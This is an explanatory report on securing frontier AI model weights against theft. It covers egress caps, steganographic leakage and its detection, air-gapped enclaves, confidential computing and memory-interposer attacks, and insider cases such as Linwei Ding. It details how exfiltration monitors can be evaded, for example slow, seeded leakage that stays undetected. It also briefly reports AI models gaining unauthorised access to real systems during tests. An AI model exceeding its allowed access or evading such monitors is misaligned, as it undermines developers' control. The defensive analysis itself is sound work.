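Developers often compress models to about 4 bits per weight to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress further, because the thief can repair the damage later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that this could shrink a model 16 to 100 times. At 16 times, the 18.5 days in the table become about 28 hours. Their evidence is weaker at the top of that range, since they retrained and tested only small models. One with 7 billion parameters lost much of its score on a knowledge test at about tenfold compression. A developer should still calculate its cap from the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be far smaller than the file on its disks.

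The cap also has to apply to the combined outgoing traffic of every site that holds a copy of the model. If 20 data centres each allow 10 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls all of them can take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it in 22 hours. Keeping fewer copies therefore lowers the total rate at which data can leave, and also leaves fewer sites to guard.

A cap on outgoing data only slows a theft, which is useful if someone is likely to detect it. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the intruder each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. They set *p* at 0.1% for an intruder who keeps activity low. An 18.5-day theft then succeeds 98% of the time, and a cap ten times tighter only reduces this to 83%. If *p* is 5%, the same theft succeeds 39% of the time, and the tighter cap reduces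 this to less than one in 10,000. Rate-limiting hardware therefore adds little protection if the developer neglects its alerts.

### A model with many users

Suppose a developer's servers send customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text each. That is 4 megabytes a second, or 2 terabytes in about 5.8 days. The developer can't set the cap below this rate without cutting off customers. An intruder couldn't use all of it, since customers would notice if their answers turned to gibberish. But Brown and colleagues assume that hidden data could take up to a tenth of ordinary text, and at that rate the theft would take 58 days.

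If only 1,000 employees use the model and each receives 100,000 tokens a day, the total output is 400 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing 2 terabytes would take more than 13 years. Even if the developer set the cap ten times higher to allow for busy hours, a thief would need 500 days. Staff who run large numbers of AI agents would generate far more text, but most of it could stay inside the protected environment. A cap therefore protects an internal model much better than one with many customers.

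Outgoing data is harder to limit when a model generates images, audio or video. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who reads ten pages of generated text a day receives 240,000 bits. They estimate that one image a day raises this about 50-fold, half an hour of speech about 1,000-fold, and half an hour of video nearly 40,000-fold. A developer can reduce the risk by generating media on separate servers that don't hold the main model, and capping how much data can pass between those servers and the ones that do.

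An early proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, compares a model's size with the total size of everything it will write. In its example, a future model takes up 100 terabytes and writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. At four bytes a token, the books would be 32 times the size of the model. Compressed to one bit a token, they would be the same size as the model, and at a tenth of a bit they would be a tenth of its size. The case for capping outgoing data from a public service therefore depends largely on how far the developer can compress the answers.

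The proposal's author, who is not a security specialist, gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to resort to physical theft, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra layer of security. Upload limits are less promising for small, cheap models, because people use these models more heavily relative to their size.

### Sending fewer bits

Some ways of reducing outgoing data have little downside. The servers don't need to send a customer's question back, and they can keep rejected drafts and most of the model's intermediate reasoning inside.

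To compress the answers, Redwood Research suggests placing a weaker model, one the developer could tolerate losing, on both sides of the boundary. Inside, the strong model writes an answer and the weaker model estimates how likely each successive token was. An encoder then uses fewer bits for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. Outside, a decoder uses the same estimates from an identical copy of the weaker model to recover the exact text.

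Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed chatbot conversations this way to 18% of their original size, and to 9% after adapting the weaker model to the topic. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answer more briefly before encoding it reduced this to 3% or 4% on mathematics problems, but the customer then receives the rewrite instead of the original answer. Tenfold compression would let the developer in the earlier example cut its cap tenfold. This would more than offset a thief compressing the weights fourfold, but not sixteenfold.

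The same researchers tried a much more extreme method, in which the strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers. A small model attempts the problem, asks the strong model questions about its attempt and revises it using the answers. This corrected between 7% and 72% of the small model's mistakes on problems that the strong model could solve, though the 72% figure comes from just 12 problems. The small model often did about as well when it answered its own questions, which means much of the improvement came from reviewing its own work. On hard competition mathematics, it did slightly better without the strong model's help.

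Rinberg and colleagues propose the strictest limits for the most capable models and looser ones for weaker models. The principle is sound, but ten bits per answer is not yet enough for real work. Even the ordinary compression needs more engineering, because both copies of the weaker model have to calculate exactly the same probabilities. A tiny numerical difference between machines can garble the rest of an answer.

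### Hidden data in permitted answers

An intruder who controls the servers can hide stolen data in model answers that look normal, a technique called *steganography*. The developer can't close this channel without shutting down the service, but it can check the answers for hidden data.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a model's answers with a second, trusted server. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but a starting number called a *seed* determines the random choices. The trusted server repeats some of the work with the same seed and compares the results. Differences may mean that someone has altered the answer, but they can also arise because different machines round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to allow for differences that rounding could explain.

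On a model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the share of traffic that an intruder could use for hidden data to under 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model that produces roughly a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check doesn't block anything itself, and it helps least against an intruder who leaks data from thousands of servers at once and finishes before anyone can respond.

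The 2025 work left open how to combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 method by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This gave false alarms on nearly every harmless stream of answers and missed one type of attack entirely. The paper's replacement method adds up weaker evidence over time. It raised no false alarms and caught every intruder who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Intruders who had the seed and leaked slowly often stayed undetected for all 250 answers of the test.

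One setting that the researchers never detected leaked about 0.03 bits per token, which is slow enough to be tolerable for weights. At a million tokens a second, leaking the 2-terabyte model would take 17 years, or about one year with sixteenfold compression. But a 256-bit cryptographic key could leak within a few long answers, so developers shouldn't keep valuable keys in the memory of machines that serve customers.

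A cap doesn't protect small research secrets either. At 10 Mbit/s, a 10-megabyte folder of training code leaves in eight seconds.

Developers can also prepare for the cap to fail. Brown and colleagues embedded a hidden mark in a model's weights that records which data centre held the copy and when. If that copy were stolen, investigators could use the mark to identify which site to examine. The mark survived further training, but the researchers didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

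### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced its own egress limits in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where the weights are kept. The limits were among more than 100 new security controls. Most of these controls were established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic called the egress limits more unusual and experimental.

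Anthropic's announced controls limit outgoing bandwidth and detect unusual use of it, which can reveal a possible theft. Security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and said it expected "over time" to reach limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's models.

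To limit outgoing data, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving and why. It says this early work improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Other developers would probably have the same experience. A scheduled job that copies checkpoints to outside storage, like K2-Horizon's, routinely sends out the whole model. The developer has to move that backup inside the boundary before it can set a meaningful cap on outgoing data.

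Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks, but not against state attackers who specifically target the company. It called the limits a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

### The draft SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard of March 2026 applies these ideas to an entire research network. Members of the SL5 Task Force, a project of a US non-profit organisation, wrote the draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, as the task force's leaders. The task force aims to give US developers the option of reaching SL5, and the draft's target is 2028 or 2029.

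Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. They add that the people listed don't necessarily endorse the contents. Informed people have probably criticised the design, but their contributions don't commit their companies to building it.

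The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The design is unproven in operation.

#### An air gap with enclaves inside it

The outer layer is an *air-gapped* network, meaning it has no connection to any outside system. Developers train models on it and use them internally. It can include several data centres and offices, as long as each meets the draft's strict rules for physical security.

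The weight enclaves are smaller isolated networks within it. They hold the weights and the systems used to train the model, run it and study its internal workings.

Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. The draft allows faster experimentation outside the enclaves, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves in confined machines. Google's rules had no good place for new code that needs the newest model. Under the draft, that code runs outside the enclaves and sends requests to the model.

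That works well when the experiment needs only the model's answers. A researcher who studies the model's internal calculations needs far more data. If a model produces a million internal values for each token, at two bytes each, recording them takes 2 megabytes per token, compared with four bytes for the text. At 10 Mbit/s, sending out one token's values takes 1.6 seconds. The analysis therefore has to happen inside the enclave, using signed code, and the researcher has to wait for approval after each change to that code.

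#### A limit in hardware

Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave, because an intruder who takes over every computer inside can reprogram a software limit but can't make a slow physical link carry data faster than it was built to. Redwood Research suggests putting several independent meters from different manufacturers on the outgoing cable, and using one-way cables for incoming data where possible.

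Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. They don't set a specific rate, because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. To reduce how much data has to leave, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or having the strong model send out only a plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

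Each enclave has to fit within a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives.

Traffic between sites on the wider network passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. If one device has a flaw or a backdoor, an eavesdropper tapping the cables, as happened to Google, would still have to break the other device's encryption. The draft also requires accelerators whose data the host machine cannot access.

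#### What the air gap leaves open

This design does not cover serving customers, because the network has no public systems. A developer that wants to sell access to one of these models must either keep a copy outside the network or add a controlled connection to it, and both weaken the protection.

Developers also have to bring training data, software and security patches in across the air gap. The draft requires them to hold outside data in a separate area until they have screened it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The air gap is therefore a better defence against theft than against sabotage. It also does not stop an intruder from misusing a model without removing it, or an employee from walking out with a drive.

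Developers also have to check that the isolation works. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside company's test environment mistakenly had internet access. The draft builds on a catalogue of US government security controls that calls for regular exfiltration tests. For an enclave, that could mean trying to send out a large dummy file by every available route.

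### Training across several sites

Developers may want to train one model at several sites because no single site has enough electricity or chips. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training "may prove infeasible" under their rules.

In ordinary training, the chips calculate how each weight should change, then combine their results before taking the next step. These proposed changes, called *gradients*, include one number for every weight, so a full set is about as large as the model. For the 2-terabyte model, sending one set between sites takes 18.5 days at 10 Mbit/s and 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. Both are too slow for a long run, which has hundreds of thousands of steps. Sending a set in ten seconds requires a link that carries 1.6 terabits per second, and an intruder could use that link to send out the entire model in the same time. The rate cap can't prevent this, because each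 legitimate transfer is about as large as the model.

The simplest option is to keep the main run at one site and use the others for separate work, such as smaller models or data preparation. This limits the size of the run to what one facility can power. A developer that chooses this option has to plan the building years ahead, which is one reason the draft appeared so long before its target date.

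A second option is to exchange results less often and send them on drives. In a speculative example from Thiergart and colleagues, sites train by *reinforcement learning* (the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) and exchange gradients once a day by courier. The 2 terabytes of data would fit on one drive, but daily deliveries are too slow for sites to exchange gradients after every training step. K2-Horizon's largest run took roughly 400,000 steps, which would last more than a thousand years at one step a day. Each site would therefore have to take thousands of steps alone between deliveries, and nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good as one trained with frequent exchanges.

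Exchanging results less often lowers the bandwidth the link needs, but not by enough for a network cap to protect the weights. If each site takes 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, and the exchange can take as long as those steps, the link needs only 3.2 Gbit/s. At that rate, an attacker could still send out the whole model in 83 minutes.

The remaining option is to relax the rule and allow a fast encrypted link between enclaves. This is less risky than a fast link to the internet, because it leads to another protected site. A thief would have to divert the traffic and break both layers of encryption, or control the devices that encrypt it. But an intruder in one enclave could reach the other, and the boundary would have a fast connection where the design depends on a slow one. Training would also stop if an encryption device failed and shut down the link to protect the data.

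Thiergart and colleagues list the security of such links as an open question and invite evidence that could change the requirement. The encrypted link is probably the most practical choice for a developer that has to train across sites soon, but the developer should then describe its protection as weaker than the draft's.

### Objections from the people who would use it

Thiergart herself raised several of the practical objections in her 2025 talk *Security*. She said that engineers don't want to move to data centres in the desert and that government-style separation of information would reduce productivity too much. She also left open whether developers could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The draft addresses the first objection by allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco, but each office needs the same strict physical protection, including a ban on wireless devices.

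Anthropic doubted that it could isolate its networks soon enough. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that early discussions had left the company "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. Anthropic thought powerful AI might arrive in that period, and an air gap would then come too late. In May 2026 it postponed its study of a highly secure research environment by four and a half months to work on ordinary security improvements first.

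Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the study was meant to test, at very small scale, isolated networks, a few limited remote connections called "green lines", and matching physical security. Anthropic put little effort into the physical security of the prototype it reported in October, so it tested whether people could work under such rules more than whether the rules would stop a nation-state attacker. Anthropic has not published its measurements of the lost productivity.

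It nevertheless plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". That is a sensible place to start because the software that runs a finished model changes more slowly than research code, and its output is mostly text.

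## Protecting models while they run: encrypted hardware and physical attacks

A weight enclave limits what can leave over the network, but the people who administer its machines may still be able to read the weights. If the developer rents the machines, those people work for another company. Encryption can keep the weights from them, but ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running.

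Encryption *at rest* protects stored files, such as a checkpoint on a disk, and encryption *in transit* protects data as it crosses a network. Neither protects the weights during a calculation, because the chips need the unencrypted numbers. On an ordinary server, the weights are then readable in the host's memory and on the links between chips, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The host's operating system or someone with physical access can read them.

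*Confidential computing* protects data *in use*. The chips still compute on unencrypted data, but only inside a *trusted execution environment*, which the hardware closes off from the rest of the machine. RAND's SL4 calls for this kind of protection.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

On Nvidia's accelerators, the protection covers a GPU and part of the host's processor (CPU) together. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the process:

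1. The GPU starts up and loads only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. The CPU, from Intel or AMD, creates a *confidential virtual machine* and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.
2. Software in the virtual machine and firmware in the GPU agree on a secret session key. They can then exchange messages through the host without the host being able to read them.
3. The GPU and the CPU each produce a signed report of their identity, firmware and settings. This is *attestation*. The GPU signs with a private key that Nvidia fused into the chip during manufacture and that no software can read.
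4. A verification service compares the reports with known good values. If they match, the developer's key server sends the model's decryption key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.
6. The model runs, and its answers leave the protected area encrypted. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU and destroys the session keys.

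Someone who steals the stored file gets only encrypted data, and an administrator who starts the job on an unprotected machine doesn't get the key. Attestation usually happens only at startup, so it may not reveal later changes.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

With this arrangement, the host's administrators, its operating system and hypervisor, and the provider's remote staff can no longer read the weights. Most servers also contain a second small computer that technicians use for remote repairs, with access to nearly everything in the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU gives that computer only basic information about the card's health, so it can't be used to read the weights either. Administrators can still switch the machine off, since Nvidia doesn't try to prevent that.

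The developer still has to trust Nvidia, the CPU maker, the firmware both companies sign and the code it has authorised itself. Attestation identifies the running program but doesn't establish that it is safe. If approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder copy the weights, the hardware will also shield the intruder's activity from administrators. The key server's list of approved programs is therefore a new point of concentrated trust, and changes to it should require review and two-party control.

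Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from fragmented documentation and experiments on the GPU's kernel module, the only open-source part. The researchers could offer only reasoned speculation about some components.

Two attacks in 2026 show how much confidential computing depends on the CPU makers. Tom's Hardware reports that a technique called Fabricked gave a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines. It exploited flaws in how the chip routes memory requests during startup, worked every time and could forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's older Milan processors. The chip uses that secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. Neither attack required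 physical access, so developers can't assume that confidential computing is vulnerable only to physical attacks.

### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. Protection reduced the amount of text models produced per second by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and often by 30% to 40% with standard software.

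Much of the difference comes from how often the CPU sends the GPU an instruction. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on because it travels over an encrypted channel. One 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions per step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Bundling many instructions into one removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, bundling all of them reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Other software changes let the GPU keep working while the CPU collects its results.

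Encryption reduces performance more when answers are short. When eight GPUs processed 1,024 tokens of input, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens but about 1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the input, and this overhead is a smaller share of the total work when the answer is longer.

Nvidia measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on its newer B300 GPUs. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss, though the larger of two models reached capacity with fewer simultaneous requests when protected. Nvidia and Confidential.ai both have an interest in reporting low losses, but Asad and Grunseid also publish the configurations that performed badly, and their explanation of the overhead predicts the slowdown they measured. Speed is no longer a good reason to leave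 the weights unprotected when serving customers.

Training slows down more. Asad and Grunseid found that steps took 10% to 13% longer, or 24% longer with the 8-bit numbers some developers use to save time. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so software changes can't remove it. At 13%, a 90-day run would take about 12 days longer.

Protection also makes research harder. Nvidia's full confidential mode disables detailed performance measurements because they could reveal what a program is doing. A development mode restores them, but researchers who use it on real weights give up some of the protection.

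### Protecting many chips at once

A large model needs many GPUs, so the links between them need protection too. In eight-GPU mode, Nvidia's Hopper generation encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs.

Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. The hypothetical 2-terabyte model from the egress calculations would not fit, but a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight would. A frontier training run needs thousands of GPUs, so most of the connections would lie outside any one protected group.

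Connecting protected servers is difficult because a network card normally reads GPU memory directly, and confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried between 3.5 and 10 GB per second, versus about 52 without protection. They did not measure training across servers, but the slowdown there could be far larger than 13%. A newer standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards join the CPU's protected area and exchange data directly. The CPU and the devices must all support it, and the tested system did not yet.

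According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs from the generation after Blackwell. That would be enough for the 2-terabyte model, but training across many racks would still depend on protecting the network between them.

Nvidia's current 72-GPU Blackwell racks probably lack the CPU protection that its scheme requires. They use Nvidia's own Grace CPU, which is built on processor cores designed by Arm. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Nvidia fixed Grace's design before Arm had finalised its confidential-computing architecture.

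### The 2025 attacks on memory encryption

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard. All three target the CPU's side of the protected area.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | The motherboard | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
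| WireTap | About $1,000 or less | The server | A key that signs Intel attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The memory slots and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The Belgian university KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the weakness lies in the hardware architecture and is not easy to fix. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap from second-hand electronics. The Hacker News (2025) puts its cost at about $1,000, including the instrument that records the signals.

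Those two attacks worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the WireTap team then extended their method to DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

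The equipment is within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's lowest class of attacker. The main obstacles are now skill and physical access to a server.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to *deterministic* encryption. If the CPU writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats, and can sometimes deduce a secret from the pattern. Nvidia prevents this repetition on the link between CPU and GPU by changing one input to the encryption with every message. Intel's earlier design for personal computers also prevented it, but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up that safeguard on servers to protect up to 1 TB.

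#### Forged attestation

TEE.fail matters most to an AI developer because it defeats the check that controls the model's decryption key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from a fully updated Intel machine. With it, they could sign reports describing a protected virtual machine when there was no protection. They could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A key server that relied on these reports would send the decryption key to a machine where the attacker could read everything.

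An attacker can carry out this attack with any suitable server, including one they have bought, so guards at the developer's data centre don't prevent it. The attacker still needs the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server.

The best available response is for the key server to accept only CPUs on a list of specific chips that the developer knows are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, and Intel (2025) says owners can use their certificates to show which machines they control. This is easier for an AI developer than for a public service that accepts anyone's computer, because the developer knows where it runs its models. The key server should also accept requests only from the developer's own protected network.

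#### How the chip makers replied

Intel replied that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and that it did not plan to list the first two attacks as official vulnerabilities. It said an optional integrity mode on its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel said the later attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change its position. It also told the researchers that it couldn't fix the encryption by updating existing chips.

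AMD gave a similar answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it planned no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection.

Nvidia's white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, revised in August 2025, lists protection against "basic physical attacks", including those that use interposers on memory, as a goal. It excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD to protect the CPU's memory, and both exclude these basic attacks. A developer should therefore compare the exclusions of every supplier in the system, because the supplier with the weakest protection limits the protection of the whole system.

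### When the attacker can enter the building

The chip makers' position is reasonable for many customers, because a remote criminal can't easily install the interposer on a machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that this need for physical access makes machines in a tightly guarded data centre harder to attack.

A state can. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes, and says its attack leaves no trace. Hardware in training clusters fails often, so a technician opening a server attracts little attention. A state could recruit that technician, use legal powers over a data centre on its territory, or intercept a server on its way from the factory. (Tampering during manufacture is a separate problem.)

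For a developer that rents machines, the exclusion of physical attacks also weakens the original reason for using confidential computing, which was to avoid relying on the provider's staff. The hardware keeps out administrators who only have software access, but its makers assume that whoever controls physical access to the memory slots is trustworthy, and on rented machines that is the provider. The developer still gains considerably, because it has to trust a smaller number of technicians and guards instead of many administrators.

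An intercepted shipment could also defeat the list of approved CPUs. If a state extracted a server's attestation key during delivery and then sent the server on, the developer might add that CPU to its list without knowing that the attacker could forge attestation reports from it. Inspecting the server for an interposer would not reveal the theft if the attacker had already removed the interposer. The developer therefore needs both secure transport and the network restriction on the key server, so that a copied key is useless from outside the network.

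### What the draft SL5 Standard asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect model weights even when an intruder controls the host or physically attacks the hardware. Their draft treats the accelerator as a separate security domain. Data arrives encrypted from its source. The accelerator blocks the host's access to part of its own memory before decrypting data there, and restores access only after encrypting the results. The host can't override these settings.

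Each accelerator needs an identity key fused in during manufacture and a separate secure component for storing keys. Accelerators must authenticate one another without relying on the host before they exchange data, and they must encrypt every link between them. The draft also calls for physical tamper protection around the processor cores and memory where data is readable. The enclaves' rule that only signed code may run also applies to the small programs that carry out individual operations, such as multiplying matrices.

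Current products don't meet these requirements. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection, as in the Fabricked and TEE.fail attacks, may therefore access the weights without attacking the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues also criticize commercial threat models for excluding physical attacks.

The third shortcoming is vulnerability to *composition attacks*, in which an intruder who controls the host combines approved operations in an order that leaks data. For example, running a model requires one operation that copies numbers within memory and another that sends out answers. An intruder could run them in a sequence that sends out weights instead. This would remain possible even if the accelerator controlled its own memory.

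The draft suggests two defences. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, and the developer no longer has to trust the CPU. Alternatively, the developer can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of these leaks data. This doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but it makes the software more complex. Both defences suit a finished model better than research, where an experiment may need a new sequence of operations every hour. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the defences can work for training and for studying a model's internal calculations.

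They also leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They urge developers to negotiate with chip makers while new designs can still be changed, because hardware features take years to develop. The target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little time to influence the chips that developers would use.

### Hardware built to hold weights

Another possibility is a specialised device that would guard weights against theft or misuse. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Such a device, called a "tamper-proof secure weight module", came eighth in importance, and confidential computing came fourth.

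The closest existing product to a weight module is the hardware security module, which companies use to protect signing keys. A weight module would ideally work the same way and process queries without releasing the weights. But running a large model takes far more computing power than signing and requires many accelerators. Nvidia's B300 tests allowed each GPU up to 1,100 watts, so a sealed box with eight of them would have to remove almost 9 kilowatts of heat without leaving an opening that an attacker could use. Technicians would also need a safe way to replace failed parts.

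A smaller module could hold only the decryption keys and leave the calculation to ordinary accelerators. It would be easier to build, but the weights would be readable outside the module, so their safety would depend on the accelerators' own protection. A full module that also does the calculation would protect better against a state attacker, but developers cannot buy one yet, and building it is still a research priority.

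### Shielding against electromagnetic leakage

Electronics give off radio signals as they run, and their power draw varies slightly. Both can reveal something about the data they process. Governments call the study and prevention of these leaks *TEMPEST*. An eavesdropper may be able to exploit these leaks from outside the room, without touching the equipment or its network.

The draft SL5 Standard requires shielding around rooms with protected systems, and power conditioning to stop signals from escaping along electrical lines. It also requires shielded racks built to NSA specification 94-106 for the computers that process the most valuable models.

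The leaks are much more dangerous for keys than for weights. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 bits a second, an eavesdropper would need about 500 years to collect the 2-terabyte model, but only about a quarter of a second to collect a 256-bit decryption key. The eavesdropper would still need the encrypted file, so shielding matters most where someone might obtain both the key and the file.

Shielding also blocks the radio signal of a planted device, such as an interposer that transmits what it records. In a data centre, this may matter more than blocking accidental leaks, because a deliberate transmitter can send far more data. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the racks need, and consider a reduced version of the NSA specification. The amount of shielding affects the design of the building and its cooling, so a developer can't easily postpone the decision until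 a threat appears.

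## Insiders, compartments and research secrets

An *insider* is someone with authorised access to a developer's buildings, systems or information who harms the developer, deliberately or not. Encrypted chips and shielded rooms do little against insiders. The term covers employees, contractors and suppliers' technicians, but people disagree about whether it covers cloud providers' staff.

### Careless, disgruntled, recruited and coerced

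A *careless* insider means no harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that one of the major risks to research secrets is staff letting something slip in casual conversation, at a conference or at a party. A *disgruntled* insider acts on a grievance, often without outside help. A *recruited* insider works for someone else, perhaps for money, status or conviction, and may have taken the job in order to do so. A *coerced* insider acts because of a threat, for example against relatives whom a state can reach.

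Careless, recruited and coerced insiders need different remedies. Training helps a careless employee but won't stop one who has been recruited. A coerced employee needs a safe way to report the threat, and won't use it if the likely result is dismissal. The categories also overlap, since a grievance makes someone easier to recruit and a careless mistake can give a spy material for blackmail.

### Why states use insiders

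Recruiting an insider can be much cheaper than breaking in. In October 2026 a US court sentenced two men linked to Chinese intelligence over attempts to recruit US military personnel. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) mentions a cash drop of $10,000 and an instruction to arrange another payment of about $20,000. A zero-day exploit can cost far more. Well-paid AI researchers would probably want more money than soldiers do, so a state may rely more on ambition, loyalty or threats.

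Network defences miss insiders because insiders use a correct password and an uncompromised laptop to open files they are allowed to open. An insider can also tell a state where the valuable files are and which actions set off alarms, which makes a later remote attack easier.

Recruitment is risky for the state too, because the target may report the approach and an arrest can expose the people who run the operation. But the 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes to research secrets as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. These routes include overhearing a conversation, which even an amateur can do.

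### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps accelerators run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading them to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year.

Ding took designs for training clusters rather than model weights. The files described Google's own accelerators, its GPU systems, its custom network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The jury heard that the files included more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

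Google already had many of the usual controls. It required two-factor login, identified each device, logged transfers to outside storage and limited these files to staff whose work related to them. Ding got around the monitoring by pasting text and screenshots from internal pages into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF and uploading the PDFs. According to The Wire China, a Google security employee testified that this removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as the author and the original folder.

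The amount of normal activity also made him hard to find. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded about six million events a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would still produce about 60 false alarms a day.

In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. An investigator called him, and Ding said he had no other job. The investigator had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, then closed the case. Ding had taken the call in China, where he was raising money for his own company. Google's camera footage later showed another employee scanning Ding's badge in California on 4, 6 and 8 December, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google's system for comparing the locations of employees' badges and laptops didn't flag the difference.

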